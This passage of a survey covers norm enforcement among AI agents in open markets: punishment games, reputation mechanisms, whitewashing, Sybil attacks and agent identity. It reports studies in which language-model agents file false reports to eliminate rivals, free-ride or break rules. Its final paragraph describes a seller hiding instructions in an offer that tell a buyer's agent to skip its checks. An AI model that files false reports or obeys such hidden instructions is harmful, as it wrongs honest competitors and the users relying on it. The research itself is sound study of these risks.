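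Agents can adjust the kind of sanction as well as its size. De Lima and colleagues let 400 simulated agents choose between gossip, which was free but limited to a set number of messages per round, and punishment, which cost the punisher tokens. The agents played a public goods game in groups of five. Each could pay one token into a pool, which the game tripled and divided equally among the group. If two of the five contribute, everyone receives 1.2 tokens, so contributors gain 0.2 and free-riders gain 1.2.

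A quarter of the agents always contributed and never punished, and another quarter did neither. A third quarter always contributed, and punished when they detected too many free-riders in their group. The last quarter also punished in such groups, but stopped contributing. Agents started with 50 tokens, and any agent whose balance fell below zero left the game.

The experimenters compared two ways of choosing a sanction. In some populations, agents chose between gossip and punishment at random. In others, the worse an agent's reputation, the more likely others were to punish it rather than only gossip about it. An agent with a reputation of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, faced punishment 80 per cent of the time.

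When a punishment took 2 tokens from its target, agents that chose sanctions at random never raised cooperation above 70 per cent. When it took 5, they reached 100 per cent after about 70 of the 100 rounds. Agents that chose by reputation reached full cooperation at both levels, and sooner when the punishment took 5. They probably did better because they spent their tokens punishing the worst offenders and used the free sanction on the rest.

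Free-riders in this game free-ride in every round whatever happens to them, so the rise in cooperation does not mean that any of them reformed. De Lima and colleagues attribute the late rise under random choice to the free-riders' deaths. In effect, a series of fines excluded them. That may be enough for a market, but a seller that loses its account for lying could open another under a new name, which the game did not allow.

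### Whether learning agents take up punishment

Most of these agents punish because someone programmed them to. The programs in de Lima and colleagues' game fix who punishes. Villatoro and colleagues let agents change how often they punish, but leave what agents lose by punishing out of that decision, which removes the free-rider problem.

The agents in Mahmoud and colleagues' simulation did consider what they lost by punishing others, but they still learned to punish most violations because their neighbours punished them for letting violations pass. This supports the idea that a norm to punish can keep enforcement going. It is weaker evidence that such a norm can start from nothing, because the agents began with random probabilities of punishing, so some were already punishing both violators and bystanders in the first round.

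Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where agents learn from experience how to act in a simulated world, have found other ways to give agents a motive to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2023), every agent could see a public record of who had sanctioned what. The agents shared nothing else, neither their rewards nor their programs. Each agent used the record to train a classifier that sorts conduct by whether the group approves of it. Each also had a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group.

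With these two additions, agents that began without norms developed them. A few chance punishments of the same act lead the classifiers to label it as disapproved. The agents then punish it more often, which strengthens the label. Vinitsky and colleagues also investigated when this helps the group achieve good outcomes. The mechanism does not favour useful norms over useless ones, because an agent that copies the group's disapproval also copies its mistakes.

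The design suits an open system because competing firms might agree to publish sanctions even if they would never publish their agents' programs or profits. But it does not solve the hard problem of getting firms to build agents that are motivated to punish in line with the group. A firm that left this motivation out would avoid the burden of punishing and still benefit from the order that the others maintained.

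### The use of silly rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners adopted pointless norms by accident, such as a rule against moving while facing east. Groups may have reason to keep such rules. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) that silly rules help members find out whether their group enforces its rules.

A member needs to know whether the group punishes violations to judge whether staying is safe. A buyer that trusts the platform to punish liars can pay in advance, and one that does not should trade elsewhere. But the buyer may rarely see anyone break an important rule, and when it does, someone has already been harmed. If the group also enforces a rule that every offer must begin with a greeting, the buyer can gauge the group's willingness to punish by watching what happens to sellers that forget, and a failure to punish them does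 almost no harm.

To illustrate how much this can add, suppose a newcomer thinks the platform is equally likely to be strict, with 60 per cent of violations drawing a sanction, or lax, with 10 per cent. Each sanction it sees multiplies the odds that the platform is strict by 6, and each unsanctioned violation multiplies them by about 0.44. In its first month it sees one false description, which draws a sanction, so the odds are 6 to 1. If it also sees ten sellers omit the greeting and six of them are sanctioned, those ten cases multiply the odds by about 1,800. If the platform were lax and only one of the ten were sanctioned, the ten cases would divide the odds by about 250.

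Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled groups in which only some members punish and nobody knows how many do. They found that silly rules made a group more robust when members began to doubt its stability, because the members soon saw enough punishment to regain their confidence. Silly rules also helped members adapt when too few punishers were left, because they found out sooner and could leave.

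The argument holds only if agents that enforce the silly rule also enforce the important one. On the platform, they could easily fail to do so. Any program can detect a missing greeting, but only the buyer that opens the crate can discover a used pump, so strict enforcement of greetings might coexist with widespread fraud. A seller could exploit this by following every trivial rule perfectly. Silly rules also take effort to follow and enforce, and each one gives newcomers another way to offend by mistake.

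Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a different benefit. Their reinforcement learners gathered berries in a simulated world where one kind was poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so agents had trouble working out which berry had made them ill. In some runs eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and in others a harmless berry was taboo as well. Agents could punish those that broke a taboo.

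Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness. Adding a silly rule, a taboo on a harmless berry, further improved the group's overall returns. With two taboos there were more violations, so agents got more practice at punishing. They learned to enforce the taboos before they learned to comply with them, since an agent has little reason to comply until others reliably punish violations.

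If silly rules work by giving practice, they should matter most while agents are learning to enforce, and a 2020 version of the berry study did find the better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. If they work by giving information, they should remain useful for as long as members come and go or doubt each other, which always happens in an open system. Agents that arrive already able to enforce norms would need silly rules only for the information.

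The berry study also leaves open why agents punish at all, because the experimenters gave them an incentive to punish those that broke a taboo. It shows that agents can learn to punish when they have such an incentive, but nobody has set one up on the parts platform.

### Language-model agents in social dilemmas

Language models are trained on a lot of text about fairness, fines and free-riders, so they may punish or cooperate without any training on the specific game. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this early on with groups of language-model agents that shared a resource, such as a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch and discussed it, and then the remaining fish doubled, up to the 100-ton limit. Five agents could therefore catch 10 tons each per month indefinitely, but if they took much more, the stock would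 eventually collapse.

Only the strongest models of the time sustained the shared resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication was critical to their success. Agents also did better when the experimenters prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The agents could not fine each other, only reproach or persuade. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2024 or before.

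Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) added costly sanctions in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Their agents repeatedly played a public goods game adapted from behavioural economics and could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend its own resources to reward contributors or penalise free-riders.

Some models built up a high level of cooperation and kept it, some wavered, some slowly cooperated less, and some followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering, struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary models cooperated consistently.

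One possible explanation is that reasoning models work out that they can gain by free-riding. But further reasoning would show that everyone loses if all agents free-ride, and a repeated game gives them time to act on that. So the result may reflect how these particular models reasoned, or what their training rewarded, more than reasoning itself. The result does show that more capable agents don't necessarily enforce norms better.

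Agents may also sanction readily but to little effect, as they did with Anchor, the persistent offender in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). The agents detected and responded to violations, but they lacked a controller that noticed the sanction was not working and an evaluator that tried something else.

### From games to open systems

Across the experiments, agents did not keep punishing others at a loss to themselves merely because the group would benefit. When punishment lasted among learning agents, the designers had added a penalty for failing to punish, a motivation to side with the group, or a direct reward for punishing. Language models are a partial exception, since some kept up cooperation without any of these additions. Their reason for doing so presumably came from training, so developers could unintentionally remove it when they train the next version.

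Two simulations conflict over whether self-interest is enough to sustain punishment. In Mahmoud and colleagues' simulation, agents that learned only from their own payoffs maintained a high level of punishment. In Villatoro and colleagues' simulation, agents that responded only to payoffs were unstable, and stability depended on concern for the norm. The rules of the two games explain much of the conflict. Only the first game let agents punish bystanders who failed to punish, so in the second no payoff favoured punishing, and the experimenters had to induce it by other means.

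All of these games make punishment easier than it would be on the parts platform. An agent either contributes to a pool or doesn't, so there is no argument like the one over whether a part was "as new". In de Lima and colleagues' game, gossip is always true and punishment always reaches a defector. The experimenters also decide in advance what agents can do to one another, but a buyer in a real market might invent a sanction, such as ordering a hundred pumps and cancelling the order.

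Most of the simulations also give every agent the same way of learning or calculating penalties. A formula that produces matching penalties when every agent uses it may lead to conflict when one firm's agent uses a different formula and classes the others' penalties as excessive. A more realistic test would put agents from several developers into one market, let each developer replace its agent at any time, and check whether any of the agents still punished dishonest sellers a month later.

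## False reports, changed identities and other abuse of peer enforcement

Agents can use the power to punish violators against honest competitors. Suppose two firms sell the same pump on the parts platform, and the operator closes a seller's account when enough complaints come in. One firm's agent can win customers by lowering its price or by falsely complaining that the other firm's pumps are second-hand. False complaints may be more profitable, since they can remove the competitor altogether and the operator never sees the pumps.

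### What misaligned agents do with the power to report

Ye and Steinhardt tested whether language-model agents would abuse reports in this way in three simulated environments. In one, agents advertised products on a social network and competed for simulated users' votes. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and users voted for the better answer. In the third, agents caught fish from a shared lake. Each environment had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and ran for up to 15 rounds. Agents could report each other, and an agent that lost its place because of a report earned nothing from then on.

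Half of the agents in each population were good and half were bad. The experimenters made some of the bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They made others with prompts that ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon.

The simplest mechanism, Naive, removes every agent that anybody reports. On the social network and in the chatbot contest, the trained bad agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports, although nobody had told the bad agents to lie. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. As a result, Naive removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in these two environments.

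At the lake, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this is because an agent that overfishes harms everybody who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting real offenders. Advertisers and chatbots, by contrast, gain from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. Two firms that sell the same pump would also gain from each other's removal, so the parts platform should expect false reports. Even at the lake, agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

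### Five ways to handle a report

Each of the other four mechanisms is meant to fix a weakness in an earlier one. In Checked, a small language model reads the reported agent's recent public actions and the reporter's reason, and the platform removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. This filters out many false reports, but the platform has to run the model for every report. There is also no penalty for a rejected report, so an agent that lies can try again in the next round.

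Backfire removes any reporter whose report fails the check. This discourages agents from flooding the platform with false reports, but it punishes one honest mistake as severely as repeated lying. A good agent can even be removed for a correct report if the model wrongly rejects it.

RepVote keeps a record of each agent's reports instead. If the model has upheld $v$ of an agent's reports and rejected $f$, the agent's reputation as a reporter is

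$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + v}{\alpha + \beta + v + f}$$

Ye and Steinhardt set $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, so every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the mechanism adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score and checks the target once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while a frequent liar needs support from other reports. An agent that files a false report loses influence but keeps its place in the system. A liar can keep some influence by mixing in true reports. If it files one true report for every two false ones, its reputation settles near 1/3.

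EscRepVote makes such mixing harder. It counts false reports more heavily than true ones, and each new false report more heavily than the last. Counting every false report $k$ times gives the first formula below, and counting the $j$-th false report $kj$ times gives the second, which EscRepVote uses:

$$\rho_{asym} = \frac{\alpha + v}{\alpha + \beta + v + kf} \qquad \rho_{esc} = \frac{\alpha + v}{\alpha + \beta + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

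Suppose an agent has filed four valid reports and four false ones, and $k = 3$. The formulas treat it as follows:

| Penalty for false reports | Reputation | Reports at that reputation needed to trigger a check |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (RepVote) | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 | 2 |
| Three times the weight | 6/19 ≈ 0.32 | 3 |
| Three times the weight, escalating (EscRepVote) | 6/37 ≈ 0.16 | 5 |

With a constant penalty of three, an agent that lies half the time keeps a reputation of about 0.25, however many reports it files. If the penalty escalates instead, the agent's reputation continues to fall towards zero.

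Escalation would eventually hurt honest agents too. A buyer whose reports are wrong 5 per cent of the time would have a reputation of about 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. This decline hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a market that runs for years would need some way to discount old mistakes.

### How well the mechanisms worked

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked what share of violators and what share of compliant agents each one removed. They turned this into a score on which 1 is no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. These are the averages over eight runs for four of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent:

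| Mechanism | Social network, trained bad agents | Chatbots, trained bad agents | Lake, trained bad agents | Chatbots, explicit orders to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in five, all with agents whose prompts hinted at or ordered abuse. Such agents lie so often that they soon get removed. But Backfire did worse than chance in the chatbot contest with trained bad agents. EscRepVote is therefore safer for an operator that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect, though Backfire would work better against blatant liars.

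The experiment simplifies the problem by making every agent either good or bad and by including none that try to fool the language model that checks reports. Another language model labelled afterwards which agents had really broken a norm, but it missed some violations that a stronger model caught, so some of the reports counted as false may have been true.

Checking is also easier than on the parts platform, because the checker can see the advertisement or the catch directly instead of relying on a rival's report of what was in a crate.

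Finally, no agent could leave and come back. Otherwise, the reporter whose reputation fell to 0.16 could start again at 0.67 by opening a new account.

### Returning under a new name

Researchers call it whitewashing when an agent sheds a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey, notes that this works whenever joining is easy and a newcomer's score of zero ranks above a negative score. On the parts platform, a seller that returns under a new name also escapes its suspension and any unpaid fine.

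In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts at once. It can use them to praise itself or to slander a rival, which the survey calls ballot stuffing and bad-mouthing. Under EscRepVote, a firm with ten new accounts would have ten reporters, each with a reputation of 2/3. The token scheme selects checkers at random, which protects it against small groups of colluders but fails if one firm secretly owns a large share of the accounts.

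One defence against whitewashing is to treat newcomers so badly that nobody wants to become one again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated the losses this causes. In their model, agents meet in random pairs each period, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat that meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done. After each period, a share $x$ of the agents leaves for good, and newcomers replace them.

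If agents cannot change their names, they can deter cheating by cheating only those that cheated in the previous period and cooperating with everyone else, including newcomers. If agents can freely change names, one can cheat, gain 1 unit of payoff, and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

Friedman and Resnick's remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established agents, which sometimes cheat it in return. Suppose a tenth of the agents leave each period. For the loss from starting again to cancel the gain from cheating, established agents have to cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. The average payoff per period is then

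$$1 - \frac{x}{2 - x}$$

or about 0.95, compared with 1 when names are permanent. Newcomers bear this loss, although most of them have done nothing wrong, and they recover part of it later by collecting dues from others.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one that transfers payoffs from newcomers to established agents. Established agents must expect sufficiently higher payoffs than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under new identities, and these transfers are the least wasteful way to create that difference. A group could instead distrust newcomers only after somebody has cheated, but in a large group somebody cheats by accident in almost every period, so newcomers would almost always face distrust.

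Newcomers' dues can be milder than being cheated. On eBay, a seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers may have to accept lower prices. A new seller on the parts platform might have to wait for payment until the buyer has opened the crate.

The platform could also charge a fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to stop a large firm from cheating and returning under a new name may be more than a small workshop can afford.

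Friedman and Resnick also propose a pseudonym that each participant can get only once per market. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity but need not learn its pseudonym. They compare the method, known as a blind signature, to an envelope with carbon paper inside. The applicant puts its new name in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that the applicant has not done this before, then signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the name. Members then cooperate with certified names and cheat all others. An agent that ruins the reputation of its certified name cannot get another, so honest newcomers no longer have to pay dues.

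### Trust from several sources

Without certified names, a buyer has to combine whatever evidence it can find about a seller. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, designed a trust model for open systems that draws on four sources: the buyer's own experience, rules about types of agent, reports from other buyers (witnesses), and references that the seller supplies. Each source $k$ gives a trust value $T_k$ between −1 and 1 and a reliability $r_k$ between 0 and 1. The user sets a weight $W_k$ for each source, and overall trust is

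$$T = \frac{\sum_k W_k r_k T_k}{\sum_k W_k r_k}$$

For example, a buyer that has never dealt with a seller might have this evidence:

| Source | Trust value | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience | None | 0 |
| Rule that ordinary sellers deliver slightly less than they promise | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Witnesses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Seller's references | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, overall trust is 0.52. If several bad purchases then give the buyer's own experience a value of −0.6 and a reliability of 0.9, overall trust falls to 0.08. The later version of the model, in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006), also gives direct experience less weight as it ages. A user can set the rate so that, for instance, a rating loses half its weight in five days.

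References help new sellers, which can collect a few after a handful of sales. A sensible seller shows only its best references, so they probably overstate its quality.

In a simulation with 100 service providers of varying quality, agents that used FIRE gained about 40 per cent more than agents that used SPORAS, a central reputation system. SPORAS gives newcomers the lowest possible reputation, so nobody can improve a score by returning under a new name. Huynh and colleagues attribute FIRE's advantage to the extra weight it gives an agent's own experience. In their simulation, the quality of a service depended on the customer's distance from the provider, so other customers' ratings could mislead.

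Those ratings were all honest, however, so the result does not show how FIRE would cope with a rival's lies. Huynh and colleagues say that assuming honesty is unrealistic for an open system. Huynh's later thesis, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, adds a model of how credible each reporter is. Another trust model, TRAVOS, compares what a witness said about a seller with what the buyer later finds for itself, and gives less weight to witnesses that prove wrong.

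This approach suits the parts platform because it needs no central checker. A buyer that has opened crates from ten sellers can check a witness's reports on all ten against what it found. But a buyer that has just joined has no experience to check reports against, and a witness can earn credibility by telling the truth about nine sellers and then lie about the tenth, its competitor.

Distrust can also spread further than the facts justify. *Guided Self-Organisation in Open Distributed Systems* (Kantert, 2018) describes a "trust breakdown" among agents that do computing jobs for one another. Several attackers join and overload the system, so agents start refusing jobs from everyone. Their peers interpret the refusals as uncooperative and refuse jobs in return, until every agent works alone. The system usually does not recover by itself.

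As a remedy, Kantert proposes that the agents elect a "norm manager" that watches the ratings and changes the norms when trouble starts. It can make entry easier for newcomers when it sees no attacks and harder when it does, so honest newcomers face less suspicion in quiet periods. In a simulated sensor network under attack, over 95 per cent of messages arrived with the norm manager, compared with 30 per cent without it. But the agents depend on the manager alone to interpret the ratings correctly, and false ratings could mislead it too.

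### Identifiers for agents

Whitewashing and Sybil attacks both require one party to pass for several. Proof-of-personhood schemes prevent this among people by tying each account to a biometric measurement or a network of acquaintances. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that neither method carries over to AI agents, because they have no body and anyone can copy them with almost no effort. No current standard guarantees that two agents are independent.

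Much recent work therefore ties each agent to the person or firm behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three tools. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal entity, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. Certification confirms facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID holds this information for one running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same program may serve different users and behave differently.

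*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes identity binding as a defence against a Sybil attack in which one agent registers many identities and has them all endorse it. Each person gets at most one root credential, and every agent is linked to a person, so the reputation system can detect that the endorsements all come from the same source and ignore them. A firm that reopens its account under a new name would also keep its old record. The defence depends on how well people are checked, since a dishonest firm could pay strangers to lend it their credentials.

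An identifier can also stay the same while the agent behind it changes. A firm could earn a good reputation as a seller with an honest model and then replace it with a dishonest one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that swapping models is a way to evade reputation systems, and proposes cryptographic identities that would reveal tampering. If the identifier is also tied to the firm, buyers at least know whom to hold responsible after the swap.

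In June 2026 Estonia announced plans to give AI agents official digital identities. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that the aim is to extend Estonia's existing system of delegated authority to agents that act for people, not to give agents legal rights.

### What happens when identities are cheap

A registry that gives out identifiers without checking who is behind them does little to prevent abuse. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a system launched in January 2026 for registering and rating AI agents. It runs on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, and anyone can join. By mid-May it had over 170,000 registered agents on the three blockchains studied, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a working service or other point of contact.

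The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake reviewing in 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers. Removing these reviewers' ratings left no valid ratings for 16 per cent of the rated agents on one blockchain, 78 per cent on another and 87 per cent on the third. The median cost of creating or destroying a reputation was between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents.

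The registry also accepts almost any number as a rating. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The protocol's designers warn users not to rely on a plain average and expect them to choose which reviewers to count, but the services that would tell users which reviewers to trust do not exist yet.

Payment records may be harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by tracing chains of payments from the sellers that a buyer already trusts. If a buyer trusts seller A, and other customers of A have also paid seller B, those payments count in B's favour. A thousand fake customers that have paid only B add nothing, because no chain connects them to anyone the buyer trusts. To create a connection, an attacker has to spend money with trusted sellers.

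Ramji and colleagues tested this on records of 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings of 813 buyers cost 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similarity between customers. But a payment shows only that somebody bought a pump, not that the pump was new. An honest seller with no customers yet also has no chain of payments, and so again starts at a disadvantage.

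### The privacy objection

Identifiers that make agents accountable can also expose the people who use those agents. Flanagan (2026) worries in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that different services could use the identifiers to connect one person's activities. An agent's instructions may reveal more than ordinary browsing does. For example, someone may ask an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Even if no single company knew all of that, several companies that saw the same identifier could piece it together.

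Flanagan also points out that a service often doesn't need to know who is behind an agent, and may only need proof that the agent is authorised to make a purchase. Chan and colleagues similarly say that binding an agent to a person need not make that person's identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or the agent could show only that some real person is responsible for it.

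Such proof is enough for a single purchase, but a reputation requires other agents to recognise the same seller over time. Friedman and Resnick's pseudonyms allow this within one market without linking a participant's activity there to its activity elsewhere. A seller expelled from the parts platform for fraud can therefore start with a clean record on another. If several platforms agreed to share one set of pseudonyms, the seller's record would follow it to all of them, but honest buyers' purchasing histories would follow them too.

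## Building an open system whose agents govern themselves

The people who build the platforms decide whether a seller's record follows it from one platform to another. They write the rules of entry and run the shared infrastructure, such as the offer board and the payment system. But other firms write the agents, and a builder cannot predict how a mixture of agents will behave by testing each kind separately.

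*Emergence World* (2026) compared simulated societies of language-model agents. In a society where every agent ran on Grok, 4.6 per cent of actions broke an explicit rule. In a society that mixed several models, Grok agents broke rules in only 0.4 per cent of their actions. Claude agents broke no rules in a society of their own, but broke rules in 3 of their 8,168 actions in the mixed society. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed society's 237 violations. There were few agents of each kind, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the builder of such a mixed society would gain more from a way to deal with two persistent offenders than from stricter rules for everyone.

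### Four ways to specify an open system

A builder has to state the rules in a form that other firms' agents can use. Artikis and Pitt compared four ways of doing this. They asked what kinds of rule each approach can express, whether outsiders can verify compliance, how the system deals with violations, and what software can do with the rules.

They were particularly interested in institutional power, the ability to change a system's official facts. Any agent on the parts platform can send a message that reads "this account is closed", but only the operator's message closes the account. An agent can have this power without having permission to use it. If a seller's agent accepts an order at a price its firm has forbidden, the sale may still be binding.

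In an artificial social system, the designer publishes a list of forbidden actions before the system starts. If everyone obeys, the system stays in acceptable states and every agent can still reach its acceptable goals. Some designers also look for laws that forbid as little as possible, or that agents can easily learn. The approach suits robots that share a factory floor, but it provides no way to deal with agents that break the laws, such as a seller that lies.

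Enterprise modelling describes an organisation as a set of roles, each with goals, policies and authority over other roles. An agent with authority over another can assign it goals. This works inside one company, but competing firms would be unlikely to let each other's agents assign goals to their own. Artikis and Pitt also found that the approach sometimes confuses institutional power with permission.

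Commitment protocols record what agents owe one another. A commitment has four parts:

$$C(x, y, G, p)$$

Agent $x$ is committed to agent $y$ to bring about $p$, and group $G$ settles disputes between them. When a buyer pays for a pump, the protocol could create a commitment from the seller to ship it. The seller can ship the pump or delegate the job to another warehouse, and the buyer can release the seller from the commitment. The seller's agent can use planning software to find a sequence of actions that meets its commitments.

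Electronic institutions grew out of a study of fish auctions. They divide an activity into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment, and specify which role may send which message at each point. One version put a program called an interagent between each trader and the auction house to block forbidden messages. Another let traders break some rules but fined them for it.

| Approach | What it makes public | What it prevents | What it leaves to the agents |
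|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial social systems | Forbidden actions | Harmful states, but only if everyone complies | Goals and legal plans |
| Enterprise modelling | Roles, goals and authority | Acts that need a power the agent lacks | How to achieve the role's goals |
| Commitment protocols | Who owes what to whom | Nothing by force | Which commitments to make and how to meet them |
| Electronic institutions | Roles, scenes, message formats and norms | Forbidden messages, where interagents block them | Which of the permitted messages to send |

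All four state their rules precisely enough for outsiders to verify compliance, at least if the rules don't refer to an agent's private beliefs. Only electronic institutions had developed ways to deal with violations. Artikis and Pitt preferred fines to blocking in many cases, because a rigid system may discourage agents from joining and a blocking device can fail.

The parts platform could combine two of these approaches, using scenes to control the order of offers, payments and complaints, and a commitment to record each sale. The builder would still need sanctions for false descriptions, because no arrangement of messages can prevent them. Computing time is another limit, since one tool for checking that an institution's norms are consistent takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. When Artikis and Pitt wrote, nobody had demonstrated software that offered planning,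 compliance checks and proofs together while a large system was running.

### Where the norms come from

A designer can write the norms in advance, the agents can agree on them while the system runs, or norms can emerge unplanned from repeated behaviour. In *Engineering the emergence of norms*, Haynes, Luck and colleagues suggest that a designer can use emergent norms by detecting a pattern, evaluating whether it helps, and encouraging or discouraging it.

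Suppose buyers on the parts platform start photographing each pump as they open the crate, and some sellers come to expect a photograph with every complaint. At first this is only a convention, because nobody punishes a buyer that takes no picture. It becomes a norm when sellers criticise such buyers or refuse to deal with them. The operator may decide that photographs settle disputes faster, and encourage the norm by adding a photo field to the complaint form. Or it may decide the norm is harmful, for example because sellers use it to dismiss complaints from honest buyers whose agents have no camera.

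Agents can also make norms by contract. Two firms might agree that one will deliver pumps every Monday and pay a penalty for each late delivery. The contract does not need the consent of other agents, but it binds only the firms that signed it.

Unwritten norms have three defects, which Haynes and colleagues take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Members may disagree about what the norms require, nobody can change them deliberately, and enforcement is haphazard. Such norms can be slow to change. For example, many army officers felt obliged to defend their honour by duelling even after the law prohibited it.

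Hart's remedy adds three rules about rules. A rule of recognition identifies the norms in force, a rule of change sets out how to change them, and a rule of adjudication specifies who judges violations and how. On the parts platform, the norms in force could be those on a public page, members could change them by a two-thirds vote, and a panel could rule on disputes.

Haynes and colleagues add that a norm obliging witnesses to punish does not make up for the lack of an official enforcement agency. This is a serious objection to relying on peers alone, but the platform can have all three of Hart's rules and still let its members carry out the sanctions, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

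Emergent norms can also be manipulated. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe experiments in which a small group of language-model agents that consistently used a different convention could convert the whole population to it once the group reached a critical size. A firm with enough accounts could use this to make "new" an accepted description of refurbished pumps on the platform. A rule of change protects against this if it counts firms rather than accounts.

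### How hard it is to compute good norms

Ideally, a builder could describe the system and its objectives to a computer and get back a suitable set of norms. Huang and colleagues call this problem norm synthesis. Its difficulty depends on whether the norms are static, meaning they always forbid the same actions in the same state of the system, or dynamic, meaning the forbidden actions can also depend on what happened earlier.

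Static norms are sometimes not enough. Huang and colleagues give the example of two customers who keep requesting the same goods from a producer that can serve only one at a time. The objective is for every request to eventually succeed. When both customers are waiting, a static norm can forbid serving the first, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. Either prohibition shuts out one customer for good, and without a prohibition the producer may serve the same customer every time. A dynamic norm can require the producer to alternate between the customers, because it keeps track of whose turn it is.

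Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 1995 that finding static norms is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of norms achieves the objectives, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds such a set in polynomial time when one exists. Huang and colleagues proved that the dynamic problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it can always be solved in exponential time but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. If the work doubled with each additional state, a system with 50 states would take about a million billion steps.

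These results concern the worst case, and many real systems may be much easier. They are a reason to design norms for small parts of a system, such as one queue or one type of sale, and to check proposed norms instead of searching for perfect ones. Both results also assume that the agents obey, so even if a computer found perfect norms, the builder would still have to work out why a seller should comply.

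### Formal norms and norms in ordinary language

Classic multi-agent systems usually express norms in logic. Bădică and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent entering a park must pay a fee, written as a formula that a program can apply directly. Language-model agents more often get their norms from training and from instructions such as "always respect user privacy". Enforcement then happens mostly before the act, when the agent declines to do something its instructions rule out. Bădică and colleagues object that it is practically impossible to know what a concept such as privacy means to the model.

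Suppose the parts platform formally defines a pump as new if no customer has bought it before. All programs with access to sales records can apply this definition and will get the same answer. But a pump that the manufacturer has run for 300 hours at trade fairs also counts as new. A norm in ordinary language, such as "do not mislead buyers about a pump's condition", would cover this case, but it would leave room for disputes over whether a five-minute factory test makes a pump used.

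These disputes could be common. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each agree with the platform's panel in 90 per cent of borderline cases, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree with each other in 18 per cent of those cases, and each may believe that the other is breaking the norm.

When a norm changes, a classic agent can store the new rule in its database. A language model does not permanently learn a rule from being told it once, so somebody has to include the rule in its instructions each time or retrain the model. If the platform changes its definition of "new", for example, it could attach the current definition to the form sellers use to post offers.

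Ordinary language also makes it easier to hide an attack. A seller could put a sentence in its offer that instructs the buyer's agent to skip its usual checks. A formal message with fixed fields gives the seller fewer places to hide such an instruction.

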